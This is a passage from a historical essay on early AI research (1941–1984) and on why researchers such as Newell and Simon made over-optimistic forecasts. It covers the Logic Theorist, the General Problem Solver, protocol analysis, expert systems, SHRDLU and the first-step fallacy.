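Several people who had taken part in wartime science were not among the most optimistic about AI, which is some evidence against the idea that wartime success made researchers overconfident. In January 1941 the mathematician Norbert Wiener hired the engineer Julian Bigelow to help him design a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived. According to KubeDojo's *The Cybernetics Movement*, an unsigned online history, a government section under Warren Weaver funded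 the work. In 1955 Weaver was at the Rockefeller Foundation, where he gave McCarthy's proposal only restrained support. Bigelow came to Dartmouth in the summer of 1956, and Solomonoff noted that he was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. Rochester, who had spent seven years on radar, would not say how many generations his problem might take.

McCarthy and Minsky, on the other hand, were teenagers when the war ended. Good had worked as a codebreaker and was also an optimist, so optimism did not depend on seeing the wartime projects only from outside, where they may have looked more impressive. These are only a few people, but they show that the same experience was compatible with either view.

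Not every audience was convinced. Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation offered McCarthy $7,500 for five weeks instead of $13,500 for two months. He called it "a modest gamble" on a field that was still difficult to grasp clearly, and reported much hesitancy about risking a substantial sum. McCarthy recalled that IBM tolerated AI research in the mid-1950s but turned against it in 1959. MIT, however, was enthusiastic when he and Minsky asked for a laboratory in the spring of 1958. McCarthy credited this to the Dartmouth project, which had named the subject and brought it to the attention of engineers.

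The climate explains the predicted dates least well. McCarthy and colleagues gave no dates in 1955, even though stories about electronic brains had been circulating for nine years. Simon and Newell gave theirs in 1957, and as evidence they listed things that computers had recently done, including their own program's proofs of theorems.

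## The General Problem Solver and the hope for a few general methods, 1956–1976

The theorem-proving program that Simon and Newell cited in 1957 was the Logic Theorist, which they had written with J. C. Shaw of RAND. By then they were working on a far more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They hoped that a few methods could solve problems of every kind. If so, researchers had already done the hardest thinking about AI and now only had to apply the methods to one subject after another.

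### The Logic Theorist

In *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter, which concern statements formed with words such as "not", "or" and "if". Theorem 2.45, for example, is that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false.

The program worked backward from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would become the new one when other expressions were substituted for its variables. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "if A, then B" in which B matched the theorem, and tried to prove A instead. It could also chain implications, using a known "if A, then B" to prove "if A, then C" by proving "if B, then C". Many of these steps led nowhere, so the program used heuristics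 to choose which known theorems to try.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems. One of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, an essay on a Swarthmore College website. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a short article with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it.

They cared more about the method than the score. The abstract of their first report, *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), contrasts the program with the systematic algorithms that computers usually used, and likens its heuristics to those that people use. They estimated that one systematic procedure for generating proofs would need thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45, which the Logic Theorist proved in 12 minutes. They concluded that they had learned something about how people avoid hopeless searches. *Elements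 of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) then offered a theory meant to cover problem solving in general. Simon had already said in the 1957 speech, which Conversable Economist quotes, that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create".

In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, the logician Hao Wang (1960) showed that the comparison with thousands of years was unfair to algorithms. In the summer of 1958 he wrote an IBM 704 program that proved over 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes, all but three of which were spent on reading and printing. It proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds and theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had failed to prove after 23 minutes, in about six seconds.

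Wang had a better computer, but the main difference was that he used what logicians had learned since the 1930s. His program took a statement apart one connective at a time. Every step left something simpler, so the process had to end in a proof or a counterexample, and the program never had to guess which step to try. Wang compared Newell, Shaw and Simon's approach to using a butcher's knife to kill a chicken, which he considered unnecessary, and said they had still failed to kill it.

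Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that Wang's program had performed much better. He recalled that AI researchers had defended the Logic Theorist by saying that they wanted to know how people would solve such problems. This is a good defence of the program as psychology, but a weaker defence of a forecast about what computers would do by 1967, because the faster program owed its speed to special knowledge of logic, which would not help with chess or with writing a sick-leave policy. Wang himself thought that his approach could lead to machine proofs of difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future".

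### How GPS solved a problem

GPS relied on means-ends analysis, which means finding a difference between the present state and the goal, then choosing an action that reduces it. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky gave the example of a person on the wrong side of a door, who should go through it. If the door is locked, the person has the new problem of unlocking it, and may first have to solve a third problem, finding the key.

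A programmer had to describe each problem to GPS in terms of objects, operators and differences. In logic the objects are expressions, and the operators are rules for rewriting them. A "table of connections" lists the operators that may reduce each kind of difference. GPS then worked with three kinds of goal:

- To *transform* one object into another, it compared them and set itself the goal of reducing the most important difference.
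- To *reduce* a difference, it looked in the table for a suitable operator and set itself the goal of applying it.
- To *apply* an operator, it checked whether the object had the form that the operator requires. If not, it set itself the goal of transforming the object into that form, and the cycle began again.

One of its test problems was to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into the logically equivalent "(Q or P) and R". It solved the problem as follows.

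1. GPS compared the two expressions and found R on the left in one and on the right in the other. For a difference in position, the table gave the rule that "A and B" may become "B and A". GPS applied it and got "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. R was now in the right place, but the other part had an "if" where the goal had an "or". The table gave two rules for changing a connective. GPS first tried the one that exchanges "or" for "and", with suitable negations. That rule does not apply to an "if", so GPS would have had to change the connective before it could use a rule for changing the connective. It rejected this subgoal as no easier than the one it had started from.
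3. It tried the second rule, by which "if A, then B" may become "not A, or B". Here A was "not P", and two negations cancel, so the result was "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q was still wrong. GPS exchanged them, compared the result with the goal, found the two identical and stopped.

The trace on the web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* lists sixteen goals but only three successful rewritings. The second step is the most impressive because GPS abandoned a useless approach without any instructions specific to this problem. Minsky called GPS a landmark because it showed how to write a program that solves problems the programmer cannot solve. The programmer has to specify what kinds of things to try but doesn't need to know which will work.

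Minsky also described its most serious weakness. A program that always reduces the difference is like someone who climbs a hill in the dark by always stepping upward, and who may end up on a small peak far from the summit. The missionaries and cannibals puzzle shows the problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. After the second round trip, four people are left on the starting bank. After the third there must still be four, because a missionary and a cannibal have to come back together. A program that had to leave fewer people behind after every round trip would never finish. GPS could solve this puzzle, but only when its programmers chose the differences with some care.

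### What a person had to supply

Newell (1963) reported in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that one version's core, which made no reference to any particular subject, took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The part for logic took up another 2,100 words and the part for missionaries and cannibals 900. These were the only two subjects he had completed for that version, six years after starting on GPS.

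By this measure GPS was mostly general, which partly justifies its name. Newell wrote that the name expressed an aspiration to handle a wide range of tasks, as well as the fact that much of the program's organisation did not depend on the task. But the number of words is a poor measure of how much of the thinking people had to do. For each new subject, a person had to decide what counted as an object, list the operators, say which differences mattered and in what order, and fill in the table of connections. Newell's instructions for adding a subject describe eighteen such lists and routines. For the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, he also had to write a special routine for the boat crossings, because he could not conveniently express them as rules like those of logic.

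In the logic problem, for example, GPS's programmers had ranked the differences in advance, putting the choice of connective above the order of the letters, so the program did not have to discover this ranking. They based it partly on studies of people who thought aloud while solving such problems. Working out which differences matter, and which actions affect them, is often the hardest part of solving a problem.

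The most thorough test of how general GPS could be came from George Ernst and Newell in *GPS* (1969), a book based on a Carnegie thesis of 1966. They gave a revised version eleven kinds of task. Besides the missionaries and cannibals, these were:

- the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one
- a river crossing by a father and his sons
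- a monkey that has to move a box to reach some bananas
- a puzzle with three coins
- measuring out water with two jugs
- the seven bridges of Königsberg
- integration in calculus
- proving a theorem in a richer logic
- parsing a sentence
- continuing a series of letters

GPS succeeded at all of them except the bridges puzzle. The goal of that puzzle is to find a walk that crosses each bridge exactly once, and Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. GPS could search for one and fail, but it could not determine that the task was impossible.

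Ernst and Newell had set out to widen the range of problems GPS could handle, not to make it better at hard ones, and the examples they gave it were easy. They identified the representation of tasks as its main limit. The language used to describe a task to GPS had to be rich enough to express the task, yet simple enough for the general methods to work on the description. Each extension of the language made the methods harder to apply. All eleven tasks also came with definite objects, operators and goals, unlike the task of writing Simon's sick-leave policy.

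By the time the book appeared, researchers were working on different problems. In Newell's account, the early programs had each performed one difficult task, but from about 1965 researchers turned to commonsense reasoning, using problems that would once have seemed insignificant, such as the monkey and the bananas. A second reaction began at about the same time, as some researchers came to think that intelligence depended less on search than on large amounts of specialised knowledge. Newell thought they had exaggerated, because knowledge-based programs still used heuristic search unless the knowledge supplied made the problems very easy. He called himself a partisan in this history, and he had helped to invent the method he was defending.

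### From a sufficient method to an early date

Newell and Simon (1975) made the best-known statement of the hope for generality in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in March 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions made by combining them. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. They hypothesized that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...".

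"Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. By general intelligence they meant the range of intelligent action that people have, within some limits of speed and complexity. They regarded the hypothesis as empirical and possibly false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which doctors use to decide what kind of cause to look for.

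The hypothesis implies that a suitable organisation exists, but not that it is easy to find or that human-level AI will come soon. Similarly, the germ theory of disease did not indicate when cures would arrive. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, but the first effective antibiotic against it, streptomycin, came only in 1943.

To predict an early date, a researcher must also believe that the right organisation is already known, at least in outline, so that the remaining work looks like something one could schedule. In Newell's 1963 figures, for example, each new subject needed between 900 and 2,100 words of program, so a hundred subjects would need between 90,000 and 210,000. That was a large job at the time, but a team of programmers could finish it in a few years. Newell did not make this calculation, and it would have been unsound, because it assumes that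 writing a sick-leave policy would take about as much extra programming as solving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

However, there is good evidence that he and Simon reasoned in a similar way. In the 1975 lecture they said that no limits to the hypothesis had yet become apparent, and that progress had depended mainly on the "rather modest quantity of scientific resources" and the effort of building a system for each new undertaking. They explained the slow improvement of chess programs partly by how little programming anyone had done. If the method was right, a shortage of labour was a natural explanation for delay. Yet in the same lecture they acknowledged that how a system constructs its own description of a problem, with its own operators, which people had always supplied for GPS, was "still very much on the frontier" of research.

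McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), a reply to the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report on the field, connects such beliefs with forecasts. McCarthy complained that every now and then somebody gets an idea for a general scheme of intelligent behaviour that will supposedly work on any problem once the machine has a person's knowledge of the subject. His examples were GPS, a simple form of predicate logic, the programming language PLANNER and perhaps the rule-based systems then in use at Carnegie-Mellon. For GPS and PLANNER, he wrote, the belief that any ability and any knowledge would fit the scheme had led to published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when. He added that the goals might have been achieved if the inventors had been right about their schemes.

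McCarthy's testimony is valuable because he knew the people involved and was defending AI when he wrote it. He evidently thought that correcting the mistaken belief would have changed the date, since he blamed the failure on the schemes and not on slow computers or a lack of money. But he did not identify the predictions, and GPS may have come too late to influence all of them. Newell gave 1957 as the year he and his colleagues first developed GPS, so they can hardly have had much experience of how well it worked by the time of the November 1957 speech. The Logic Theorist and the hope of generalising from it are a better explanation for that speech. GPS could have influenced Simon's forecast of 1960.

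McCarthy was not entirely impartial either. He attributed no predictions to the logic-based scheme, which was the closest to his own work. He also expected one of these general schemes to prove adequate eventually, and asked only that their inventors express their hopes more guardedly. In the same review he mentioned that he would lose £250, his part of the bet that David Levy later won, if chess programs had not got beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978.

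Good also relied on one general method to supply everything the designers left out, though his was a neural network's learning rather than a symbolic scheme. The explanation covers him if it is about trusting a single method of any kind.

### Naming programs after what they were meant to do

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a funny essay about bad habits in the field, all of which he admitted to having himself. One was using "wishful mnemonics", which meant naming part of a program after what the programmer hopes it will do. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 understood anything. He gave GPS as another example, because he thought its name had caused a lot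 of needless excitement and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more accurate.

He also made fun of researchers who describe the faults of a program's first version as though that were the same as writing the second. This habit could easily make a forecast too short, because it leads people to count work as done when they have only described it.

It is harder to show that the names misled the researchers who chose them. Newell distinguished in print between what GPS was meant to do and what it did. He and Simon had also been making large claims for their work since the Logic Theorist, which had a much more modest name. The grand name for GPS was probably more a result of their optimism than a cause of it, although it may well have misled readers who never saw the table of connections.

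### What became of the general methods

Means-ends analysis outlived GPS. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson used it in STRIPS, a planning program for the robot Shakey. People still had to describe each action by the conditions it needs and the facts it changes, but STRIPS could then work out which actions would reduce a difference, so nobody had to write a table of connections. In the 1980s Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar, a general system that sets a subgoal whenever it lacks the knowledge to choose its next step. These successes show that the methods were useful, which few critics had denied, but they did not produce a machine that could do most intellectual work.

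The better argument in Simon and Newell's favour is the later success of large neural networks, a method they did not use. From the late 2010s, researchers trained these networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, and found that a single network could then translate, answer examination questions and write programs. So the hope that one general method would work across many subjects was not foolish. These networks are hard to reconcile with the claim that symbol systems are necessary, unless analysis shows that they contain symbol structures. Training also gives them much of what Newell had to write by hand for each new subject, but it takes vastly more text and computing power than anyone had in 1957.

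## Programs built from what people say about their thinking, 1958–1984

Newell and Simon designed GPS partly by listening to people solve problems aloud. Their approach depended on the view that reasoning consists of the steps a person notices taking, so a program that takes the same steps will reason as the person does.

Newell and Simon held a more careful version of this view. They wanted a running commentary, or protocol, from which a researcher could infer the speaker's mental processes, rather than people's opinions about how their minds worked. This method is called protocol analysis.

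### From speech to rules

*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) illustrated the method with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver must find the digits that make the sum correct. The experimenter tells the solver that D is 5 and asks them to say everything that comes to mind, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If the solver falls silent for more than a moment, the experimenter says "please talk".

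From the words of one solver, Subject 3, Newell had inferred a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. Four of them amount to this:

1. If you know what a letter stands for, find a column that contains it and work out what follows.
2. If you want the value of a particular letter, find a column that contains it and work on that column.
3. If you want the values of all the letters, choose one of them to work on.
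4. If you have worked out a digit for a letter, check that the digit is allowed.

A program with these rules started with D = 5 and the goal of finding the value of every letter. Its steps compare with Subject 3's as follows.

| What Subject 3 said | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Both Ds are 5, so T is zero | Rule 1 chose the right-hand column, which gave T = 0 and a 1 to carry; rule 4 confirmed that 0 was allowed |
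| Is there another T? No | Rule 1 looked for another column with a T and found none |
| There is another D on the other side, so that is a 5 | No step |
| There are As, Ls and three Rs | Rule 3 chose R |
| Two Ls equal an R, with a 1 carried, so R is odd | Rule 2 chose the second column from the right, which gave the same result |
| R is odd because two numbers make an even number, and the 1 makes it odd | No step |

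The order of the steps matches well. Waterman and Newell left out the second 5 because they treated it as merely writing down a result, and they acknowledged that the program would need more rules to go back over a column. But the rules came from the same recording as the speech in the table, so the match shows that a few simple rules can reproduce what Subject 3 said, which is easier than predicting what he would say about the next puzzle.

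The researchers also had to interpret what he said. He said that "any two numbers added together has to be an even number", which is false, since 2 and 3 make 5. He obviously meant any number added to itself. A person who knows arithmetic corrects this without noticing, but a program that used his words literally would have learned a false rule.

There was some independent evidence that people solve the puzzle this way. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's summary of their theory as it stood in 1970, reported that successful solvers all find the letters in roughly the same order, starting with T. There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. Testing them all at five a minute would take about fifty days, yet many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes, so they must be searching very selectively. However, the order comes largely from the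 puzzle, because some columns can be worked out before others. Any careful solver with a limited memory would probably follow it, so it reveals little about how a particular mind works.

These studies encouraged Simon. In the early 1960s, he wrote that as researchers came to understand people's heuristics, "the mystery begins to dissolve" from intuition and judgment (quoted in Dreyfus, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, 1965).

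The method did not fulfil this hope. Ohlsson, who trained in it at Carnegie-Mellon, credits it in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) with explaining how people solve many puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. But an analysis typically produced a model of one person working on one kind of puzzle. Researchers had no systematic way to combine the results from different people, and Newell and Simon's search for general strategies failed. Psychologists had largely abandoned the method by the 1990s, although Ohlsson still considers heuristic search the best account of how people solve unfamiliar problems.

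### What the protocols left out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined a protocol that Simon had quoted from a chess player. It begins "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and the player then works through possible moves one at a time. Simon was interested in how the player worked through the moves, while Dreyfus asked how he had noticed the undefended piece, a rook. According to Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves, people consider fewer than a hundred positions before they move. This player still had many to consider after noticing the rook, so he could hardly have found it by examining every possibility in turn.

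Dreyfus called this noticing "zeroing in", and explained it using the psychologist William James's idea of the fringes of consciousness. A person may notice a clock's ticking only when it stops. In chess, Dreyfus argued, a player is similarly dimly aware of the whole board, and this awareness makes one part of it look promising or dangerous. He took the idea partly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who wrote about tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, for example, but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

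Dreyfus thought it made little sense to reply that the player searches unconsciously and reports only the end of the search. If unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player should let it continue until the best move comes to mind. Otherwise, the player gains nothing by searching unconsciously before searching consciously.

This is a good argument against assuming that the unreported part of thinking works like the reported part, but it does not show that a computer cannot do the noticing. By 1970 Simon and Newell had suggested that a chess player learns to recognise features such as an open file, and that each feature can become the condition of a new rule. A programmer can easily write a test for an undefended rook, but would find it much harder to write one for "he looks weak over here", another of Dreyfus's examples of what players notice.

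Dreyfus also looked at where GPS diverged from a person solving the same logic problem. At one point the person realised he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct it. Newell and Simon had reported this and admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to it. They proposed to give the program "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions". Dreyfus objected that a program that rechecked every past step at every stage would be hopelessly slow, so the person must have had some way of knowing which step to reconsider.

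Protocols also reveal little about how people decide what kind of problem they are facing. Simon and Newell gave the example of a tennis club that wants to hold a knockout tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. There are an enormous number of ways to pair the players, but somebody who notices that every match eliminates one player knows at once that there must be 108 matches, however the club arranges them. Simon and Newell said that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers to how people find such a description of a problem. They rejected the claim that problem solving consists only of finding one, since people who have solved one chess or logic problem still find the next one difficult.

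By then they had tested the theory in detail only on chess, logic and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD. All three, like the tasks that Ernst and Newell gave GPS, have definite symbols and rules.

### Whether people know how they think

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised the more basic question of whether even people's confident explanations of their own thinking are accurate.

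Part of their evidence came from a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Yet slightly less than a third of them mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said it had helped and denied that the real hint had.

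Nisbett and Wilson recognised that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to describe, so they ran experiments on more ordinary judgments.

- They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everybody denied that it had mattered. Another 378 people showed a similar preference among four different nightgowns.
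- They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for instance, a detergent. The pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs, and instead gave reasons such as that their mothers used Tide. When asked directly, about a third thought the words had probably had an effect.

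People who only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses about what had caused the participants' behavior as the participants themselves. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants were applying general theories about what usually influences people, as an outsider would, rather than remembering their own thinking. Polanyi had argued that people cannot put everything they know into words. Nisbett and Wilson added that people sometimes report things about their own thinking that they have no way of knowing.

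The experiments are less decisive than this suggests. If the word pairs raised the share of students who answered Tide from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave the answer would have given it anyway, and nobody can tell which half, so a student who mentioned his mother may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson conceded a similar point, and also that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The meaning of the stocking experiment is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite it against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no research programme had grown out of Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it was perhaps the most cited article in recent work on consciousness.

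Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They proposed that people can reliably report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, the small store that holds what a person has in mind at the moment. People asked about something they never attended to have to guess, which Ericsson and Simon argued was why the reports in studies like Nisbett and Wilson's were inaccurate. They distinguished talking during a task from answering questions afterward, when people may have forgotten what they were thinking. They also advised against taking general descriptions at face value. A person who merely agrees that he used subgoals may be guessing, but one who names particular subgoals that fit the rest of what he did is probably remembering them.

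This is a good defence of protocol analysis. Nisbett and Wilson asked people afterwards why they had made their choices, whereas Subject 3 only had to say what he was thinking as he worked. Nisbett and Wilson also said that their studies could not rule out accurate reports from people who were paying close attention to their own thinking at the time.

But Ericsson and Simon's defence also limits what a programmer can learn from a protocol. Reports are reliable only for what people attend to, and with practice people attend to fewer of the steps. Nisbett and Wilson borrowed an example from George Miller. A person asked for his mother's maiden name can give it immediately, but when asked how he remembered it, he can say only that it came to him. Both sides therefore agreed that perception, memory and practised skill involve a great deal that people cannot report.

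### How this shortens a forecast

Suppose a job has 100 equally difficult parts, but the people who do it are aware of only 20. A researcher who automates 10 parts in five years will think he is halfway done and expect to finish in another five. At the same rate, the remaining 90 parts will take forty-five years. His estimate is wrong only because he miscounted the parts. This error will probably be worst for things people do easily, because tasks that take effort, such as logic and chess, seem like the difficult part of intelligence, so automating them seems like most of the work.

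Mitchell quotes a remark by Simon that fits this explanation well: "Everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level". Simon described 100 milliseconds as the time it takes to recognise one's mother. On this view, a theory of thinking can begin after a person has recognised what is there. Minsky, whom Mitchell also quotes, eventually concluded nearly the opposite, that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The difficulty of giving machines the perception and movement that people find easy is now known as Moravec's paradox.

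Mitchell does not date Simon's remark, so it is weak evidence of what Simon believed when he made his forecasts. Simon and Newell's account of their research strategy is better evidence. The strategy had eleven steps, and perception and language entered at the eighth, as new tasks for testing a theory they had already developed. In 1970, fifteen years after they had started, they described perception and language as one of the main tasks for the next decade, which was also the last decade covered by Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960.

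Selfridge and Neisser had raised the objection much earlier, warning in about 1960 that until programs could perceive patterns, successes in mechanical problem solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs". Dreyfus quoted this warning in 1965. Simon partly saw the problem too. In 1960 he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough terrain. He seems to have thought that perception and movement would be harder to automate than office work, but not hard enough to change his predicted date.

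Protocol analysis came too late to explain the forecasts of 1957. Newell and Simon compared programs with people in detail only after they had built the Logic Theorist, and they later said that the claim that it worked as people do had rested on "slender evidence". The belief that thinking consists mainly of steps like the program's could still have influenced them in 1957, and by 1960 they had begun to collect protocols that seemed to support it. This explanation fits Good's 1959 forecast better than his 1965 forecast, which relied on a neural network.

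### Specialists who could not state their rules

In the 1970s and early 1980s, builders of expert systems tried to put the knowledge of doctors, chemists and engineers into programs. Many of these systems used rules of the same form as Subject 3's. For example, a rule might be "if a patient has certain symptoms and a certain test result, then a particular infection is likely." To obtain the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote a first version of the program, tried it on real cases and asked the specialist what had gone wrong.

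Getting rules from specialists proved slow and difficult. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Specialists could often see that a program's answer was wrong but could not state a rule that would have given the right one. The rules they did state tended to have exceptions they had never needed to put into words. Ericsson and Simon's theory gives a good reason to expect this, because specialists have practised most and so have the fewest steps left to report.

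Mitchell blames the same problem for the brittleness of expert systems, which often failed in unfamiliar situations because their rules lacked knowledge that the specialists used subconsciously. She calls this knowledge common sense, but it probably included both things the specialists could not explain and things they did not think to mention. For example, a radiologist may be unable to explain why a shadow on an X-ray looks suspicious, and it would not occur to him to mention that a patient cannot be younger than her daughter.

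The bottleneck did not prevent researchers from building useful programs. Stanford's MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules, did at least as well as the university's specialists in a blind evaluation of meningitis cases published in 1979. Specialists could evidently report enough of what they knew for a program to do some narrow jobs. Part of the bottleneck was the expense of interviewing busy people for months, which more funding could have eased. More interviews would have helped much less with the knowledge that specialists could not put into words.

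## Success in small domains and the first-step fallacy, 1960–1972

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated two predictions from the previous year's speech, about theorems and music. Citing their experience with logic and chess, they added that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the necessary problem-solving power. Dreyfus quotes the passage in his 1965 report for RAND, which largely argues that researchers had no right to extrapolate this way. Over the next twelve years, researchers produced many more small successes that seemed to support the same reasoning.

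### Draughts, calculus, analogies and algebra

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play draughts (checkers). It looked several moves ahead and scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as control of the centre. It learned by comparing a position's score with the score it got by looking ahead from there. If looking ahead gave a lower score, the program reduced the weights of the features that had made the position seem good. In 1962 the program won a game against a former Connecticut champion, but one game is a poor measure of strength, and in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title.

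At MIT, James Slagle finished a program in 1961 that solved calculus problems by turning a difficult integral into easier ones until it reached forms it could look up in a table. It solved 84 of 86 problems, most of them from MIT's first-year examinations. A few years later Thomas Evans wrote a program for the geometric analogies in intelligence tests, in which figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of five others. It described how A differed from B, then looked for the answer that differed from C in the most similar way.

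Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, also from MIT, solved algebra problems written in English. In one problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. The answer is 2 × 9², or 162. Winograd (1974) explains in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of a variable. If the problem had ended by asking how many people buy things from Tom, the program could not have connected the question with the customers.

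These were real achievements, but people had done part of the work in advance. Someone had to turn a physical problem, such as a leaking tank, into an integral before Slagle's program could work on it, and Evans typed in the coordinates of his figures because his program could not read them from a page.

### SHRDLU and the blocks world

The most impressive program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for the doctoral thesis he submitted in August 1970. A user typed English sentences to a simulated robot arm, which moved blocks and pyramids around a table on a screen. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd 1971), the revised thesis, includes a long sample conversation.

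The user first asked for a big red block. A green block was standing on it, so the program moved the green block away first. There were three pyramids, so when the user told the program to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. The user then asked it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. In the last part of this command, "it" could have meant either block. The program assumed that the user meant the taller one, reported this assumption and carried out the command. A little later, the user asked what was supporting "the pyramid". The program had just mentioned a blue pyramid in the box, so it took the user to mean that one and answered.

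The user could also teach the program words. When "steeple" was not in its dictionary, the user defined it as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then told the program to build one. It cleared a green cube and built the stack. The program could also explain its actions. Asked why it had cleared off a small red cube, it said it had done so to put the cube on a large green one. It had done that to build a stack, and it had built the stack "because you asked me to".

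No earlier program had combined grammar, reasoning and action so well. But the blocks world made the task much easier in several ways.

- The program did not have to see anything. Winograd gave it the shape, size, colour and location of every object as a list of statements.
- The list was complete. When the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program could reply that there had been only four. In a real room, a block that is missing from someone's list may be behind the sofa.
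- Nothing moved unless the program moved it. It could therefore work out where any object had been at any earlier time from a record of its own movements.
- There were only a dozen commands for handling objects, such as grasping a block, clearing its top or finding an empty space.
- The vocabulary was about 200 words, and most of them needed only the meanings that apply to blocks. "Pick up" never referred to a cold, a language or the children.

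Winograd left a few facts for the user to supply. In the thesis, the user tells the program that he likes blocks that are not red but does not like anything that supports a pyramid. In the version Winograd presented in 1974, the user speaks of owning instead of liking. When the user asks whether he likes, or owns, anything in the box, the program names the blue block and the blue pyramid in both versions. The reasoning is correct, but it uses nothing that distinguishes owning a block from liking it, such as the fact that an owner can sell the block or have it stolen.

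Winograd acknowledged in the 1974 lectures that he had picked "a tiny bit of the world", and that a program to translate a newspaper would need all the varied knowledge that a reader brings to it. The preface to his thesis gives an example in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate revolution. A translator into French must decide who "they" are, which requires knowing something about councilmen. MIT's researchers also intended to move beyond blocks. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, submitted to the Defense Department's research agency, lists projects on vision outside the blocks world and on understanding stories.

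### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had noticed the danger of extrapolating from early success in his own field, machine translation. In a 1960 survey, which Dreyfus quotes, he recalled that rapid progress had convinced many researchers that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

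Dreyfus extended the criticism to the whole of AI. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 anthology of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. He expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Forty years later he was still making the argument, using the example of a climber who expects to reach the sky by going up a hill. He called the mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Bar-Hillel.

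The reasoning that he objected to can be set out in four steps:

1. Programs now perform some tasks for which people need intelligence.
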